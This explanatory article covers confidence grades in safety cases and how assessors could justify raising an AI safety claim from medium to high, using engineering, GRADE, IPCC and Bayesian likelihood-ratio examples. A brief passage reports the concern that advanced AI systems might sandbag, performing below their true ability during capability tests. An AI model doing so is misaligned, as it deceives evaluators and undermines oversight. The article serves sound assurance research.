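# Confidence Levels in Safety Cases and the Conditions for Raising Them from Medium to High

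## What a safety case claims, and what a confidence grade adds

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why people can consider a system safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators, offshore oil companies and defence contractors have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the practice has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The broader term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument about any critical property of a system, such as its security. Few cases are equally strong in every part, so authors and reviewers can attach a confidence grade to each claim, often low, medium or high, to record how strongly the evidence supports it.

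A much-cited definition from the UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case to give a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. The definition appears in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in ASEMS, the ministry's online safety manual. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the argument concerns outcomes. A developer who shows only that staff followed good practice, or that the design meets a standard, has not yet made a safety case. The developer also bears the burden of proof, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. Under the ministry's procedure, a safety case can validly conclude that a system is "not safe enough".

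### From Windscale to frontier AI

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the reason for using safety cases, which is that a regulator can set the goals, but the people who build and run a fast-changing technology know best how to meet them. Other industries followed, usually after a disaster. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. The British safety regulator records that regulations put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into law in 1992 (HSE, 1995).

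*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) states that reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75 percent within a decade. That figure does not isolate the effect of safety cases from other changes after Piper Alpha, and critics whom Habli and colleagues cite find no robust evidence that the approach works. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006 is a well-known example of how it can go wrong. Leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, the aircraft caught fire in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the accident "a pure technical failure". The official review of the loss warned that a safety case can become a bureaucratic paper exercise.

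The frontier AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the AI versions leave out much of the original method. In aerospace, developers work on the argument from the first design decisions until the aircraft is retired, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue, once the model exists, that nobody has found it doing anything dangerous.

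### Claims, arguments and evidence

Early safety cases were long prose narratives, and reviewers had to find the argument in them. During the 1990s engineers began to set the argument out as a tree. Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging such cases, and their paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) describes the parts of the tree. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. Each argument step justifies a parent claim from lower claims or from evidence, and the steps lead up to a single top claim.

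Two notations for drawing the tree are widely used. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard, mainly emphasizes the written justification for each step. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, produces much the same tree but emphasizes its overall structure.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model cannot give a novice useful help with a serious cyberattack. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, because it rests on what the model cannot do and not on safeguards around it. The top claim has three strands under it, a strand being one claim together with the argument and evidence for it:

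- Test results: the model failed the tasks that the developer chose as signs of the dangerous capability.
- Completeness of the threat list: those tasks cover every route by which the model's help could lead to serious harm.
- Match between test and deployment: the model would do no better in the hands of real users, with their own tools and their own patience.

In Assurance 2.0, a sideclaim is a condition that must hold for an argument step to work. The completeness of the threat list would be a sideclaim, though a hurried author might write down only the test results and take the rest for granted. Logically, a sideclaim is another premise. If the threat list omits a route, the top claim does not follow, however good the tests were. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, nevertheless keep sideclaims separate from the main supporting claims because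 such conditions are "often the main source of residual doubt".

Matching tests to deployment is a different difficulty, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as the step from "something measured" to "something useful". They illustrate it with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to support armouring the fuselage. The counts were accurate, but they covered only aircraft that had returned, so they showed where an aircraft could be hit and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where the holes were not.

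It is easy to make the same mistake with capability tests. In one inability argument, Google DeepMind used tests as proxies for a model's stealth and situational awareness. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the tests gave only weak confirmation that the model lacked those abilities at the level that matters in deployment.

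A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step might be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, with invented details, in which a developer claims that it can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Part of the evidence is a successful trial of the emergency shutdown, with a sideclaim that the trial resembled real conditions. The defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure.

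Barrett and colleagues distinguish defeaters by what they attack. In the novice example, a confirmed report of a novice who did get such help from the model would rebut the top claim directly. A broken tool in the test environment would undermine the evidence, since the model might have failed for that reason alone. A difference in attempts, such as one per task in the tests and fifty for real users, would be an undercutting defeater, because the evidence may be good and still not support the claim. Authors can answer a defeater with new evidence or a changed argument, or they can assess it, judge it tolerable and leave it in the case as a residual doubt.

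A safety case always leaves some doubt. Rushby points out that engineers cannot test every path through even moderately sized software. The pioneers of structured safety cases never expected them to be proofs.

### Risk, confidence and rigour

The claim "The cyber risk from this model is very low" describes the size of a risk. It doesn't imply that the authors are sure or that they have done as much work as the stakes require, though readers easily infer both.

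Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to illustrate the difference between risk and confidence. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. In the past, one in twenty such forecasts was wrong, so the forecaster could add, "I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast. This confidence is separate from the forecast even when the forecast is itself a probability, such as a one-in-ten chance of rain.

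A forecaster can check predictions against thousands of past days, but nobody has a comparable record of frontier models that developers declared safe. Confidence in a safety case is a subjective probability, the assessors' estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. The quality of their reasons constrains that estimate, and a standard that NCC Group (2026) quotes defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim.

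The analogy relies on a distinction between uncertainty in the world (aleatoric) and uncertainty about the world (epistemic). Bloomfield and Rushby give the number of sensors that will fail during a mission as an example of the first, and whether the evidence for some property is really conclusive as an example of the second. For the AI developer, whether a particular attacker happens to get a working answer on a particular day is aleatoric, while whether the tests brought out everything the model can do is epistemic, and better tests would reduce that uncertainty. The claim itself can include aleatoric uncertainty as a probability. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that counts a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million. The assessors then use the confidence grade to express their remaining doubt about whether the claim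 is true.

Calculating with grades requires giving them numbers. In the worked examples below, medium means a probability of 0.70 that the claim is true, and high means 0.95. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a standard, and published scales differ in where they set their thresholds. Numbers help limit misreading. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that this contributed to its failure. They also warn about relying on numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather that they could not express as numbers.

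A formula from Bloomfield (2024) shows why a low risk figure means little without a confidence grade. It concerns the probability that a protective system fails when called upon:

expected failure probability = (claimed value × confidence) + (worst case × (1 − confidence))

Here the worst case is the highest failure probability that could apply if the claim is wrong. Suppose a developer claims that its misuse filter misses at most one dangerous request in 10,000, and that even if this is wrong, the filter misses no more than one in 100. With medium confidence, the expected miss rate is 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00307, or about one request in 326. That is about thirty times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the claim is false. With high confidence, the expected rate is 0.000595, or about one in 1,680.

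If the developer leaves confidence at medium but claims a miss rate ten times lower, one in 100,000, the expected miss rate falls only slightly, to about one in 333. Even that small drop assumes that confidence stays at medium, and a stronger claim usually deserves less confidence. At medium confidence, then, a lower claimed rate gives the person relying on the filter almost no benefit, while raising confidence to high cuts expected misses to about a fifth. However, Bloomfield warns against bargaining over a single number of this kind, and the result depends heavily on the assumed worst case, which also needs justification.

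To deal with that dependence, regulators like to see "backup claims" (Strigini, 2025). If the main claim of one accident in ten million is wrong, the developer can still defend a claim of one in 10,000 on other grounds. The main claim is never certain, so a backup is useful for limiting the worst case.

Rigour is the amount and strictness of assurance work that a system requires, given its criticality (how bad a failure would be). Under DO-178B, the 1993 guidelines for aircraft software, developers had to meet 66 objectives for the most critical software (Level A) and only 28 for Level D. The level reflects the consequences of failure and does not show whether the assurance work succeeded. Frontier AI has no such standard, as Barrett and colleagues note, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough, but the same principle applies. Medium confidence may be enough for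 the claim that a model will not give bad cooking advice, but for the claim that it cannot help to build a biological weapon, it leaves a 30 percent chance that the model can.

### Why grades go strand by strand

The top claim of a safety case is usually a plain yes or no, for example that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett and colleagues point out that for most practical systems nobody can assert this without qualification, so readers also need to know how confident to be. Checking the logic does not tell them, because logical soundness "lacks graduation", as Bloomfield and Rushby put it. If a developer replaces a demanding test regime with a lighter one and lowers the threshold for evidence to match, the case can remain sound although everyone should now believe it less. For an executive choosing between a full release, a release to a few vetted customers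 and another month of testing, two cases that both conclude "yes" could justify different choices, but the executive couldn't tell them apart from the conclusion alone.

A single grade for the whole case would help only a little. Buhl and colleagues want developers to explain their confidence in each claim as well as in the overall conclusion, and the novice example shows why this is useful. Suppose the test results deserve a high grade, while the threat list and the match with deployment each deserve a medium. Running the same tests another thousand times would strengthen neither of the medium claims. The threat list needs people who will look for routes the developer missed, and the match with deployment needs trials with realistic users and tools. An overall "medium" would not show which claims are weaker, so the developer could well spend its next month on the test results, which are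 already strong.

Grading each strand separately also lets assessors show exactly what new evidence has changed. An upgrade is a recorded decision to raise the grade of one strand. With the numbers used here, going from medium to high cuts the assessors' doubt about that strand from 0.30 to 0.05.

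## How published scales define medium and high confidence

Recording an upgrade requires agreed definitions of "medium" and "high". Several industries and sciences have written such definitions, which differ in what they grade, how many grades they use, what separates the top grade from the one below it, and whether they state a rule for moving up. "High" is the top grade of four in medicine, the second-highest of five in climate science, and the third-highest of six on one scale for assurance arguments.

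### Engineering levels set the work required

Safety engineers already use graded levels that are easily mistaken for grades of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby list three families. DO-178C, which succeeded the aircraft guidelines DO-178B, has Design Assurance Levels (DALs) from E up to A. IEC 61508, a general standard for programmable electronic systems, has Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) from 1 up to 4, and ISO 26262, for cars, has Automotive SILs (ASILs) from A up to D. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs).

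As with DO-178B, all three safety standards set the level according to the hazard. Aircraft software is Level A if its failure could be catastrophic, and Level B if its failure would be hazardous but not catastrophic. For cars, engineers derive the ASIL from how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can keep control. A SIL also sets a numerical target. A protective function that operates only on demand must fail less often than once in 10,000 demands at SIL 4, and less often than once in 1,000 at SIL 3. A component therefore moves to the highest level because its failure would do more harm, even if nobody has learned anything new about it.

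Suppose two developers both complete the Level A work, and one finds three defects late in the process while the other finds three hundred. Both products have the same level, but a reviewer should have more confidence in one than in the other.

EALs come closer to grades of confidence because they describe the evaluators' examination. The top two levels differ in the method of checking, since EAL6 requires a semiformally verified design and EAL7 a formally verified one. The certificate still describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not the probability that its security claims are true.

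Developers can still use a level to decide how much confidence to aim for. Bloomfield and Rushby want numerical estimates of confidence partly so that developers can relax the evidence for less critical items "in a rational and justifiable manner".

### Scales made for assurance arguments

*Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) describes a scale for grading the parts of an argument directly. The assessor judges a statement "acceptable", "tolerable", "opposable" or "rejectable", and chooses one of six levels of confidence in that decision: "for sure", "very high", "high", "low", "very low" or "lack of confidence". The scale has no "medium" level. Together, the decisions and confidence levels give 24 combinations, but the four with "lack of confidence" are equivalent, because an assessor without evidence has no grounds for preferring any decision.

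The assessor first decides whether to accept or reject the statement by weighing the evidence for each. The confidence level then depends on how much more evidence the assessor would need to be sure. In one example, the statement is that the devices supplying a health service with data conform to a European directive. The evidence supports this well, but nobody has yet carried out the formal certification, so the grade is "with very high confidence acceptable". Only the missing certification keeps the grade below "for sure", so an author can see what would raise it.

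Cyra and Górski express this in numbers with two quantities from a theory of evidence. Belief (Bel) is the support that the evidence gives the statement directly. Plausibility (Pl) is the highest value that belief could reach with new evidence. Then:

confidence = Bel + (1 − Pl)

The term 1 − Pl is the disbelief, so confidence includes everything except what is still undecided. With the levels evenly spaced from 0 to 1, "high" is 0.6 and "very high" is 0.8. If two independent arguments each support a claim at 0.6, with no evidence against it, Cyra and Górski's combination rule gives (0.6 × 0.6) + 2 × (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.84, which is closest to "very high". A second argument can therefore raise the grade if it is independent of the first. Cyra and Górski had no evidence that even spacing was right, so they recalibrated the scale using judgments from master's students.

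Bloomfield and Rushby object that assessors using methods of this type try to judge whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives objections, and how strong it is, all at the same time. A finished case in Cyra and Górski's method can still contain counterevidence, whereas Assurance 2.0 requires the case's authors to deal with counterevidence before anyone estimates confidence.

Yamamoto's scale, which Bloomfield and Rushby also review, is simpler. An assessor gives each claim a whole number from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") through 0 ("unknown") to 2 ("strongly satisfied"), and a parent claim gets the weighted average of the scores below it. The numbers are judgments about truth, not estimates of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report no criterion for telling "satisfied" from "strongly satisfied", so a score could rise from 1 to 2 just because the assessor feels more positive.

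Researchers at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, and two universities took the opposite course and removed the middle grades. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, treat a claim as true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict. Otherwise the claim is "uncertain". Strong knowledge has to meet four criteria together:

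- Direction: the evidence points consistently one way, there is enough of it, and assessors have actively looked for counterevidence.
- Interpretation: the reading of the evidence is uncontroversial, and someone has looked for hidden assumptions and biases.
- Source: the evidence comes from a trusted party with no conflict of interest, or such a party has verified it.
- Method: the investigators used recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have found their new methods appropriate.

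A claim that meets only three of the four criteria is still uncertain, even if it might be described as "medium confidence". Raising confidence requires meeting the missing criterion. For a developer that tests its own model, this will often be the criterion about sources, since the company has a commercial interest in the result. Hafver and colleagues allow one alternative, which is to treat a weakly supported claim as an assumption. Authors may do this if they have reliable means to enforce the assumption, or to detect that it has failed and respond.

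The worked example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. There is strong evidence that the tool matches human experts on a set of test images. But the top claim, that the tool is as good as a close-up inspection by an expert, is still uncertain because experts might find more cracks on the structure itself than in pictures. Nobody has yet tested the method on real cases, and a scale this strict could leave most claims about a new AI model uncertain.

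### GRADE: rules for rating evidence down and up

Medicine has a much more detailed set of rules, called GRADE, for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it. The GRADE handbook defines four grades: high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means reviewers are very confident that the true effect of a treatment lies close to the estimate. "Moderate" means the true effect is likely to be close to the estimate, "but there is a possibility that it is substantially different".

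Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out the procedure for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons for rating it down, each worth one level or, in serious cases, two:

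- Risk of bias: the researchers designed or ran the studies in a way that could distort the results.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: the studies include too few people or events.
- Publication bias: unfavourable results may have stayed unpublished.

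Reviewers grade each outcome separately, much as safety-case assessors grade each strand. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of compression stockings on long flights. They rate the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless deep-vein clots as high, based on nine studies with 2,637 passengers. They rate the evidence on superficial-vein clots as moderate, because the data do not rule out a small increase in these clots, and the evidence on swelling as low, because the researchers had not validated the measurement or blinded the people making it.

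Reviewers can raise a grade if the effect is large, if more of the treatment produces more of the effect (a dose-response gradient), or if every plausible bias would have worked against the result. For example, observational studies of bicycle helmets found such a large reduction in head injuries (an odds ratio of 0.31) that Schünemann and colleagues suggest a moderate grade. These reasons mostly apply to non-randomised studies, which start with a low grade. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers a simplified version of the system, discusses them only for such studies.

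By contrast, evidence from randomised trials is rated moderate because reviewers found a fault, and someone has to remove that fault to raise the rating to high. The handbook gives an example with four trials of testosterone treatment. The three smaller trials suggested an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, but the largest reported only that its result was "not significant". The reviewers rated the evidence down because the largest trial's data were missing. In an alternative version of the example, the reviewers obtain the data and no longer rate the evidence down, even though the estimated effect shrinks to 0.8 standard deviations.

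The rules leave room for judgment. If a body of evidence has slight problems under three headings, one reviewer may excuse them all and grade it high, while another may lower it one level to moderate. According to the handbook, GRADE does not make judgments reproducible, and its main merit is transparency. Cochrane therefore requires reviewers to justify every change of grade in writing, and prefers that two people assess the evidence independently before agreeing on any reduction.

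### An AI claim under GRADE

To test the earlier claim that a model gives novices no useful help with a serious cyberattack, suppose the developer randomly assigns 60 novices to spend a day on simulated attacks, half with the model and the internet and half with the internet alone. Four of the 30 people with the model succeed, as do three of the 30 without it. The numbers are invented. As a randomised trial, the evidence starts at high, and an assessor could then go through the five reasons as follows:

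- Risk of bias: participants know whether they have the model, but the people scoring their work need not. With blinded scorers and few dropouts, the assessor takes nothing off.
- Inconsistency: a single trial cannot disagree with another, so again nothing comes off, although nobody has repeated the result.
- Indirectness: a volunteer with one day and a simulated target differs from an attacker with months and a real one. The assessor takes off at least one level.
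- Imprecision: the success rate is 1.33 times as high with the model, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 5.5. The model might cut success by two-thirds or multiply it by five, so another level comes off.
- Publication bias: this is a small study that the product's maker paid for. Guyatt and colleagues advise suspicion when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies. If the developer could have withheld a bad result, a third level comes off.

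The evidence is ultimately rated very low, and the reasons for that rating show what would improve it. A binding promise to publish, made before the trial, would deal with the last problem. Removing the imprecision would take a large trial. Schünemann and colleagues mention a risk ratio of 1.25 as a very rough threshold for appreciable harm. If one novice in ten succeeds with or without the model, the trial would need about 2,800 people to bring the upper limit of the confidence interval below 1.25. The evidence would still be indirect, however many people took part.

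GRADE fits this claim badly. It rates estimates of an average effect, but the safety claim can fail because of a few unusually able or persistent people who don't show up in the average. Two of its three reasons for rating up, a large effect and a dose-response gradient, are no use here because either would be evidence that the model does help attackers. Only the third reason, that any bias would have worked against the result, can support a claim of no effect. For example, if testers removed the model's safeguards, gave it expert prompts and still saw no benefit to novices, that would justify raising the grade by one level.

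Medical reviewers also do not expect a drug to behave differently because someone is testing it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Cases* that advanced AI systems might "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their real ability. An assessor could count this as a risk of bias, but GRADE's risk-of-bias checklists cover matters such as blinding and missing data, and would not prompt anyone to look for sandbagging.

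### Climate science and intelligence analysis

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades scientific findings of every kind, including many that no trial could test. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high, then uses both ratings to assign one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More robust evidence and greater agreement both justify more confidence, but no formula converts the two ratings into a level. A team that wants to raise a finding from medium to high therefore has to judge for itself how much stronger the evidence or agreement needs to be.

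Older IPCC guidance defined confidence levels as probabilities. For the assessment published in 2001, medium confidence meant a probability of 33 to 67 percent, and very high confidence meant at least 95 percent. The medium range was centered on even odds, and the illustrative 0.70 for medium confidence in the worked examples would fall just above it.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) encourages authors to report the tails of a distribution as well, because unlikely outcomes can matter a lot if they are large or irreversible. Reporting the tails suits catastrophic AI risks better than reporting an average effect. Agreement is harder to apply to AI, because few people outside a company may have studied its newest model in depth, and agreement among those who have could reflect shared methods and data.

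The IPCC also has a separate scale for likelihood, on which "extremely likely" means a probability of 95 to 100 percent. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that using so many scales together sometimes confuses readers. A survey of IPCC authors, *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, found that adding "medium confidence" to a likelihood term widened the range of probabilities these experts gave. It also found that their own confidence depended more on the evidence than on agreement, although the grid has an axis for each.

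*ICD 203*, a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. To avoid confusing the two, it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An AI risk report could adopt this rule by stating in one sentence that a risk is very low and in the next how well the evidence supports that estimate.

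The directive is vaguer about the grades themselves. Confidence may depend on the logic of the judgment, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), most intelligence organisations accepted three levels (low, moderate or medium, and high) but disagreed on the criteria for them. All put the quality of sources first. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. The potential for deception is similar to the problem of a model that sandbags.

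ODNI also tells analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change the level of uncertainty in a major judgment. This makes analysts commit themselves in advance, though it is not a rule for upgrading. A developer who has written "medium, until a trial with unrestricted tools confirms the result" will find it harder to raise the grade later for a more convenient reason.

The table compares the scales on the same four points.

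| Scale | What it grades | Number of grades | What separates the top two | Rule for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAL, SIL, ASIL | Criticality, and so the work required | 5, 4 and 4 | Worse consequences of failure | None for confidence |
| EAL | Depth of a security evaluation | 7 | Formal instead of semiformal verification | Pass a more demanding evaluation |
| Cyra and Górski | A decision and the confidence in it | 4 × 6 | Whether evidence is still missing | Supply it, or add an independent argument that agrees |
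| Yamamoto | Truth of a claim | 5 | No known criterion | None known |
| Hafver and colleagues | Strength of knowledge | 3 values | Four criteria, all necessary | Meet the missing criterion |
| GRADE | Certainty of an estimated effect | 4 | A possibility of substantial error | Remove the fault, or use one of three reasons to rate up |
| IPCC | Confidence in a finding | 5 | Stronger evidence and agreement | A direction but no threshold |
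| ICD 203 | Confidence in the basis for a judgment | Usually 3 | Agencies disagree | None, but analysts name indicators in advance |

GRADE and the scale of Hafver and colleagues are the most useful models for an upgrade rule, because both make the top grade depend on whether specific faults are present, which someone can check. Neither has a record of use on frontier AI, and GRADE would need additions to cover rare successes and deceptive models.

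### How AI documents grade

Clymer and colleagues proposed an early grading vocabulary for AI safety cases in March 2024. They rate types of safety argument as weak, moderate or strong on three qualities. Practicality is how close an argument is to being usable, and scalability is how capable an AI system can become before the argument stops working. Maximum strength, the quality nearest to confidence, has these grades:

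- Weak: the argument only supplements stronger ones.
- Moderate: together with others of similar strength, it could bring the risk below an acceptable level.
- Strong: it could do so alone.

These grades are upper limits. Clymer and colleagues grade dangerous-capability tests "strong" for strength, meaning that a good set of tests could be enough, though a particular developer's tests may not be. They grade the same tests "weak" for scalability, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

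The strong rating depends on a "margin of safety", which developers can show by testing easier versions of a dangerous task. If a model fails only the full version of a cyberattack task, a better prompt or a new tool might let it succeed. If it also fails much simpler versions, as an old model like GPT-2 would, small improvements are unlikely to make it dangerous. A wide margin would be a sensible condition for raising an inability claim from medium to high, but Clymer and colleagues do not make this a rule or say how wide the margin must be.

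Some developers' published thresholds work more like safety integrity levels (SILs). Clymer and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 commitment to secure its model weights with specific measures if its systems could survive and replicate on the internet. A dangerous ability triggers more protection, just as a worse hazard triggers a higher SIL. The threshold does not specify how sure the company must be that a model lacks the ability. New terms have since appeared, including a five-category scale of evidence that has been applied to one Google DeepMind case.

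It is unclear whether any AI developer has published a rule for raising a claim from medium to high confidence. Such a rule would appear in a developer's risk reports or safety policy, so ratings for types of argument cannot settle the question. Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to publish guidelines on what evidence is sufficient, like the UK nuclear regulator's Safety Assessment Principles. Unless a developer defines its terms, a reader cannot tell whether "high confidence" means that assessors found no serious fault, as in GRADE, or only that they felt surer than before.

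## How much one piece of evidence can raise confidence in a claim

GRADE lists the faults to remove before reviewers raise a rating, but it does not specify how much one new result should change the confidence of an assessor who starts at medium. To calculate this with probability theory, the assessor has to estimate how probable the result would be if the claim were true and how probable if it were false.

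### The likelihood ratio

The first of these probabilities divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Its effect is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then becomes:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Medium confidence of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and high confidence of 0.95 to odds of 19. One of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for weighing evidence is the logarithm of the ratio. They call it Good's measure, after the statistician I. J. Good, and trace it to his codebreaking work with Alan Turing in the Second World War:

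Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Here C is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E | C) is the probability of E given that C is true. The measure is positive for evidence that supports the claim, negative for evidence against it, and zero for irrelevant evidence.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, using a one-line prompt and no tools, and the model fails. Both a harmless model and a dangerous one would fail this test, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 0.70 however many times the developer repeats the test. For the same reason, a study can raise confidence only if a different result would have lowered it. Before a study begins, an assessor can ask which result would lower the grade. If nobody can name one, the study cannot justify an upgrade.

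Evidence that looks favourable can even have a ratio below 1. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, retell Good's example about the claim that all ravens are black. There are two possible worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. Someone picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the black raven is evidence against the claim. Similarly, a developer's report of many blocked misuse attempts could be evidence against a safety claim, since the number may be large simply because there are many attackers, some of whom got through.

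High confidence in a claim after a study does not show that the study was good evidence, since the assessors may have been nearly sure already. Keynes' measure, log [P(C | E) / P(C)], therefore compares confidence after the evidence with confidence before it. When an expert moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the measure is 0.26 (in base-10 logarithms), which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm. The measure is less suited to upgrades to high confidence, because a probability that starts at 0.70 cannot even double. A move from 0.70 to 0.95 scores only 0.13, while a move from 0.10 to 0.30 scores 0.48. Good's measure ranks the first move higher, scoring them 0.91 and 0.59 respectively, because it accounts for how much doubt the evidence removed.

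Confidence after new evidence depends as much on the earlier confidence as on the ratio. If a medical test never misses a disease but gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people, a positive result has a ratio of 10. If 1 percent of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 9 percent chance of having it. Bloomfield and Rushby report that people asked about this kind of case answer 85 percent on average. The same ratio would raise confidence in a safety claim from 0.70 to 0.96, so a record of an upgrade needs to include the earlier grade and the reasons for it.

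Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a verbal scale for assessors who dislike estimating probabilities, in which "confident" stands for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5 and "surprised" for 0.1. If an assessor is confident that a harmless model would produce clean test results, and would be surprised to see them from a dangerous one, the likelihood ratio is 9, just enough to raise confidence from medium to high. If the assessor is neutral about what a dangerous model would do, the ratio is 1.8 and confidence reaches only 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby see such calculations mainly as a way to sharpen informal judgment, and they do not want a numerical threshold to become a rigid test of evidence.

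### What the tests measured and what the results mean

The ratio has to be for the right claim. Assurance 2.0 separates a measured claim, such as "no failures in n tests", from a useful claim, such as "the system is 99 percent reliable". The measured claim needs support of its own. Someone has to show that the testers used the real system, followed the procedure and had a trustworthy way of recording results. With good records this is fairly easy, and Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat the measured claim as certain. Most of the doubt enters at the next step:

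confidence in useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in sideclaim

In the novice example, the measured claim might be that the model failed all 200 attack tasks, and the useful claim might be that it cannot give a novice significant help. A sideclaim is that the testers' prompts and tools brought out everything the model can do. Suppose assessors put the first factor at 0.9 and confidence in the sideclaim at 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.72, or about medium confidence. More tasks might raise the first factor towards 1, but confidence could not exceed 0.80 until someone improved the prompts and tools. The formula leaves out the chance that the useful claim is true even if the sideclaim is false, so its result is a cautious estimate.

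Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of how a hidden weakness reduces the value of test results. They model the testing of a program with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. In the model, a correct program passes its tests 98.53 percent of the time and an incorrect one 33.07 percent, a ratio of about 3. The main weakness is the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right, because nobody has checked its quality. They then add a requirement that the specification be clear enough to test against, which makes a good oracle more likely. With this change, a correct program passes 99.45 percent of the time and an incorrect one 13.33 percent, a ratio of about 7.5.

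For an assessor who starts at 0.70, the original tests would raise confidence to 0.87 and the improved ones to just under 0.95. In the model itself, confidence in the program rises only from 99.49 to 99.85 percent, because the modellers assumed at the outset that the program was very probably correct. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) reports the same pattern for a similar model, in which a different measure of evidential weight rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while confidence barely moved. Bloomfield and Rushby say their probabilities were "plucked from the air", so the example supports only a general lesson. In an AI evaluation, the person or program that grades the AI's answers plays the role of the oracle, and checking that grader may be more useful than adding tasks.

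### From 0.70 to 0.95

To raise the odds from 2.33 to 19, an assessor needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 8.1, which means the evidence must be about eight times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The table shows how much one or two studies can raise confidence.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 2.33 | 0.70 |
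| First study | 3 | 7 | 0.875 |
| First study and an independent second | 3 × 3 | 21 | 0.955 |
| First study and a second with the same flaws | 3 × 1.2 | 8.4 | 0.894 |

The last two rows differ in how likely a dangerous model is to pass the second study after passing the first. Suppose a harmless model always passes, and a dangerous one has a one-in-three chance of passing the first study. If the second study uses different methods, the chance is again one in three, and the ratio is 3. If it reuses the same weak prompts, a dangerous model that passed once will probably pass again. If that chance is five in six, the ratio is only 1.2. It would take six studies of that strength after the first to reach 0.95, and even this assumes that a dangerous model's chance of passing does not rise further in the later ones.

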